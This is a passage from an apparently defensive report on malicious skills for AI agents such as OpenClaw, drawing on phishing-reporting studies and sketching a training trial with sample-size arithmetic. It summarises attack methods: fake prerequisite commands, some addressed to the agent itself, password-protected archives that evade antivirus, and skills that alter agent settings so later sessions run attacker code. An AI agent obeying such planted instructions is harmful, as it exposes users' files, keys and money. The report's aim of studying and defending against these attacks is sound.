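Software makers may also back down on protections that users resist. Microsoft suspended its macro block in early July 2022 and resumed it later that month, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Users are most likely to resist protections that interrupt their work. Pinning an extension to a fixed version or storing a key outside the agent's files rarely causes trouble, so users have less reason to undo these measures than to turn off a sandbox that blocks their files or a scanner that flags half the skills it checks.

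## What people can still contribute, and how to test it

Even with safer defaults, people still decide which extensions an agent needs and which accounts it may use. They are also the last check on attacks that happen outside the agent, such as when someone follows a listing's instructions and pastes a command into their own Terminal. Anyone who notices something odd can report it, which may protect others even if most of them notice nothing.

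### One alert person

When an employee reports a phishing email instead of just deleting it, the security team can remove it from everyone else's inbox. This can work even if most people miss the attack, as long as someone reports it early and the team acts quickly.

The best evidence comes from the 2022 trial in which a training page backfired. The company had also given about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues found that, on average, about 10 per cent of the reports of a simulated phishing email arrived within five minutes, 20 per cent within 15 minutes and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. They estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report the email, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. That is a fair description for 25 reports, when the chance of at least one arriving in that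 time is 93 per cent, but with eight reports the chance is only 57 per cent.

Employees' reports were correct 68 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent if reporting spam counts as correct. These averages appear to include the company's own simulations. Of the 7,191 reported emails that were not simulations, 49 per cent were harmless and 33 per cent were spam, so fewer than one in five were malicious. The mistakes made little work for staff, because an automatic filter dealt with about nine in ten of these emails. Staff had to check the other 689, or about 1.5 a day over 15 months.

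The benefit extended well beyond the emails that employees reported. In the last five months of the trial, employees reported 918 real phishing emails. When the researchers looked for similar messages, they found 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the trial.

Rozema and Davis measured how often the first report of a simulated phishing email came before the first click. They summarise the result as 36 to 55 per cent of cases, regardless of training. In their detailed results, a report came first for 9 of 17 emails overall (53 per cent) and for between 29 and 75 per cent in the individual groups, but there were too few emails to show whether training made a difference. Since 9.6 per cent of employees reported the emails and 10.4 per cent clicked, a report would come first 48 per cent of the time if reports and clicks arrived in random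 order, which is close to the overall result.

When a report came first, it was typically ahead by about half an hour. A system that removes reported emails automatically could act in that time, but a team that reads reports the next morning would be too late.

It is not clear how to get people to report more. In the 2024 Swiss study, Lain and colleagues found that promising a box of chocolates for each correct report made no difference. In the 2022 trial, employees who received confirmation that they had caught a malicious email later reported more. But only people who had already caught one could receive it, so they may already have been more inclined to report.

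### Reporting a malicious extension

A registry could combine its users' suspicions in the same way. In the earlier example, 1.9 per cent of listings were malicious, and a user suspected 30 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, so about one in 18 of that user's suspicions was correct. If 20 such users looked at each of 1,000 listings, and the registry reviewed any listing that at least six of them reported, it would review about 22 listings, including about 11 of the 19 malicious ones.

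This optimistically assumes that users judge independently and report every suspicion. A good disguise fools many people in the same way, and someone who distrusts a listing may move on to the next one without reporting it.

ClawHub already has part of such a system. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can report a skill for reasons including impersonation and suspicious install instructions, and ClawHub can hide the listing or ban the publisher. The agent refuses to install or update to a release that ClawHub has classed as malicious, according to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*.

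Registries have often acted quickly on reports from security companies. On 2 February, Snyk (2026) found a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads. ClawHub had removed it by the next day, though a renamed copy appeared within hours. ClawHub also deleted all five malicious skills that Unit 42 reported this year. Reports from unknown users may get a slower response.

Noticing a malicious extension can take much longer than removing it. Checkmarx's *How we take down malicious Visual Studio Code extensions* describes an extension for Microsoft's code editor that stayed available from May 2024 until September 2025. Microsoft removed it the day after Checkmarx detected and reported it. Only 15 people had installed it, so few users could have reported it earlier.

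The system is weakest at warning people who have already installed a malicious skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes one on skills.sh that reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The hosting platforms removed the listings within 12 hours of hearing about it, but the copies on users' computers kept running. OpenClaw users can run one command to check an installed skill against ClawHub's records and another to delete it, but OpenClaw describes no alert that would prompt them to do so.

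Microsoft has a fuller system for its code editor. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) says that users had reported more than 100 extensions by June that year and that staff usually respond within one business day. When Microsoft removes a malicious extension from the store, the editor also uninstalls it from users' machines.

Uninstalling a skill does not always end the attack. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills that left a scheduled task on the computer, and this task kept contacting the attackers after the user removed the skill. A skill in *MalSkillBench* changed the agent's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code. A useful notice would tell people to look for leftover tasks and changed settings, and to replace their passwords and keys.

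### Rules for installers

Little evidence supports most of the rules people could follow when choosing extensions, and no published trial has tested whether people can apply them.

| Rule | Evidence for it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Don't paste a command or install another program because a listing says so, and don't let the agent do it | 607 of the 703 real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* used a fake prerequisite | Skills that do their job and steal data as well |
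| Don't open a password-protected archive from a listing | ClawHavoc used one on Windows to get past antivirus scanners | Attacks that use any other kind of download |
| Find official tools through the maker's own website | 29 of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's audit imitated the name of ClawHub's tool | Malicious skills that imitate nothing |
| Don't treat downloads, stars or a "Pass" label as proof of safety | O'Reilly faked 4,000 downloads with a script, and ClawHub passed a skill with a fake prerequisite | Everything, since it only tells users what to ignore |
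| Install few extensions | Each one is another chance to pick a malicious one | Any malicious skill among the few |

The first rule has the strongest support. Unit 42 found two skills for TradingView users, and ClawHub passed one of them. That skill's prerequisite was addressed to the agent, so the rule has to cover commands that the agent offers to run.

Legitimate skills can also require other programs, so a more practical version of the rule is to look up the required program independently and get it from its maker. Snyk found that one malicious skill required a utility called "openclaw-core" that did not exist, so a user who looked for its official website would have found none. Nobody has measured how often people would wrongly reject safe skills under either version of the rule.

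Some attacks break none of these rules. Unit 42 describes a skill called letssendit, which had users' agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator could buy the token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, then sell when outsiders pushed the price up. The skill didn't need a fake prerequisite, because sending the money was part of its advertised purpose.

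Users often can't compare a skill's permissions with its purpose because, according to *Beyond Maliciousness*, most of what a skill can do is not declared in a form they can inspect before installing it. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* advises users to check credentials, permissions, the audit result, the owner, downloads and stars. It also advises them to install only what they "understand and trust", which someone who can't read code has no way to do.

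### What training costs

Training takes time even when it does no harm. A half-hour course for 1,000 employees takes 500 working hours, and people forget some of it before they need it. One employee interviewed for the 2024 Swiss study called compulsory training "an additional burden" on top of other courses and appointments. Most of the 25 interviewees were positive about the phishing tests, but they had volunteered for the interviews and their company had run such tests for years.

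Lain and colleagues also found signs of false confidence. One interviewee thought the training page was a feature that protected staff from attacks. Another said they had never received a real phishing email at work, only tests, and had failed two of those. A third had opened two emails despite being sure they were bad. A lesson about extensions could also create false confidence if it left people believing they could judge any listing, or that their employer had checked everything they could install.

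Failing a test can also cause embarrassment and stress, especially if a manager hears about it. Blame might make people slower to admit a real mistake. In the 2022 trial, only 6 per cent of employees who fell for a simulated email and saw no training page reported it immediately. Most probably did not realise what had happened, but fear of punishment would give those who did a reason to keep quiet. Delay matters with a malicious extension because the attacker can keep using stolen keys until someone cancels them.

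### Employees and home users

An employee who is unsure about a skill can ask the security team to check it. If the skill turns out to be malicious, the team can search every work computer for it, delete it and cancel any keys it could have reached. The most useful lesson for employees may therefore be a short one on whom to ask before installing something and where to report it afterwards. An employer can also block extensions that nobody has approved, which gives employees fewer chances to make a mistake.

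Someone who uses an agent at home has nobody to ask unless a friend knows about security. They have to judge the listing, spot any problem and clean up afterwards by themselves. The rule against pasted commands matters more for them than for people at work, because no employer screens listings for them.

A company with thousands of employees can expect some of them to report an attack within minutes, but a household has too few people for that. Only the registry can collect reports from many home users, and only the registry or the agent's maker can warn everyone who installed the same skill. Forced removal, like Microsoft's, helps home users most because it works even if they don't read a warning.

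### Designing the missing trial

To test whether training helps people spot malicious extensions, researchers would recruit people who already use an AI agent and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would get a lesson on an unrelated subject, such as writing clearer instructions for the agent, so that it spent the same time on training but learned nothing about security. The second would get a short lesson on malicious extensions, with sample listings to practise on and feedback after each one. The third would get the unrelated lesson and an agent with safer defaults, including a sandbox, a scanned registry and separate storage for keys.

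Over the next few weeks, each participant would use the agent for ten small jobs, such as turning an invoice into a PDF. For each job, a private registry would offer one suitable extension, and the participant could install it or do the job without it. Eight of the extensions would be legitimate. The other two would be harmless imitations of real attacks, one with a fake prerequisite and one with warning signs only in its files. Keeping the registry private would prevent strangers from installing the imitations by accident.

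These test extensions would try to read a decoy file and send the researchers the result, without stealing anything. Counting only installations would miss some of the benefit of safer defaults, because the group that has them might install just as many malicious extensions but have a sandbox that blocked access to the decoy. The fake prerequisite would run outside the agent, as ClawHavoc's did, so the trial would also test the defaults where they are weakest.

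The researchers would count how many safe extensions each participant refused, or could not use because a default setting blocked them. Otherwise, someone who refused all ten extensions would get a perfect score. Every participant would have a report button. The researchers would record the reports without removing the reported extensions, to see whether the first report came early enough to have protected other participants.

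Three months later, the same people would do another set of jobs, with new test extensions and different stories. In the Twente phone experiment, a warning seemed to have lost its effect after two weeks, so a test straight after the lesson could make training look much better than it is. Nobody would learn their results until after the retest, because feedback would act as another lesson.

Participants would agree to a study of how people use agents, without knowing that it concerned security. Telling them would put them on guard, and the people who installed ClawHavoc's skills had no such warning. The 2024 Swiss study is a model for handling this kind of deception responsibly. An ethics board approved it, nobody faced punishment beyond a possible compulsory lesson, and participants had 60 days after learning the truth to withdraw their data, which 14 did. The untrained group should also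 get the security lesson at the end, as Rozema and Davis arranged for theirs.

Participants might still become suspicious after the first malicious extension, because two in ten is far more than most users would meet. If the jobs came in random order, the researchers could analyse each person's first test extension separately.

### How many people it would need

The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect it should be able to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one (the power). If p₁ is the share of untrained people who fall for an attack and p₂ the share of trained people, the number needed in each group is approximately:

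n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. In Song and colleagues' study, 75 per cent of participants chose at least one malicious server. Detecting a fall from 75 to 65 per cent would require about 325 people per group, calculated as 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.01.

| Fall to detect | Reason for choosing it | People per group |
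|---|---|---|
| 75% to 65% | Ten-point improvement on the rate in Song's study | About 325 |
| 50% to 40% | Same improvement, if Song's 20 participants were unusually easy to fool | About 385 |
| 10% to 8.3% | A typical phishing click rate and the 1.7-point benefit in San Diego | About 4,500 |

Detecting a small effect takes many more people than detecting a large one, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups. If safer defaults cut the rate from 75 to 25 per cent, about 20 people per group would be enough to show it.

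The trial would need more people than the table shows. Three groups allow three comparisons, each of which could produce a false positive. A simple correction divides the 5 per cent risk among them, which raises the number needed per group from 325 to about 435. If a fifth of participants dropped out before the retest, the researchers would have to recruit about 545 per group, or just over 1,600 in total. The same adjustments for the San Diego effect give about 22,500 people, more than took part in the San Diego trial.

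Measuring how often people wrongly refuse safe extensions would not require a larger trial, because each participant makes eight decisions about safe extensions. Even 325 people per group would make 2,600 such decisions. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so these might provide only as much information as about 1,100 independent decisions (assuming a correlation of 0.2). That would still be enough to detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 10 to 15 per cent, which requires about 680 independent decisions per group.

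A trial with 1,600 people would show whether a lesson makes a substantial difference and how it compares with safer defaults. It would probably miss a benefit as small as San Diego's, so its organisers should state in advance that finding no effect would not prove the lesson useless. Whether the larger trial is worth running depends on how much time the lesson takes. A gain of 1.7 points might justify adding one sentence to the install screen, but it would not justify an hour of everyone's time.
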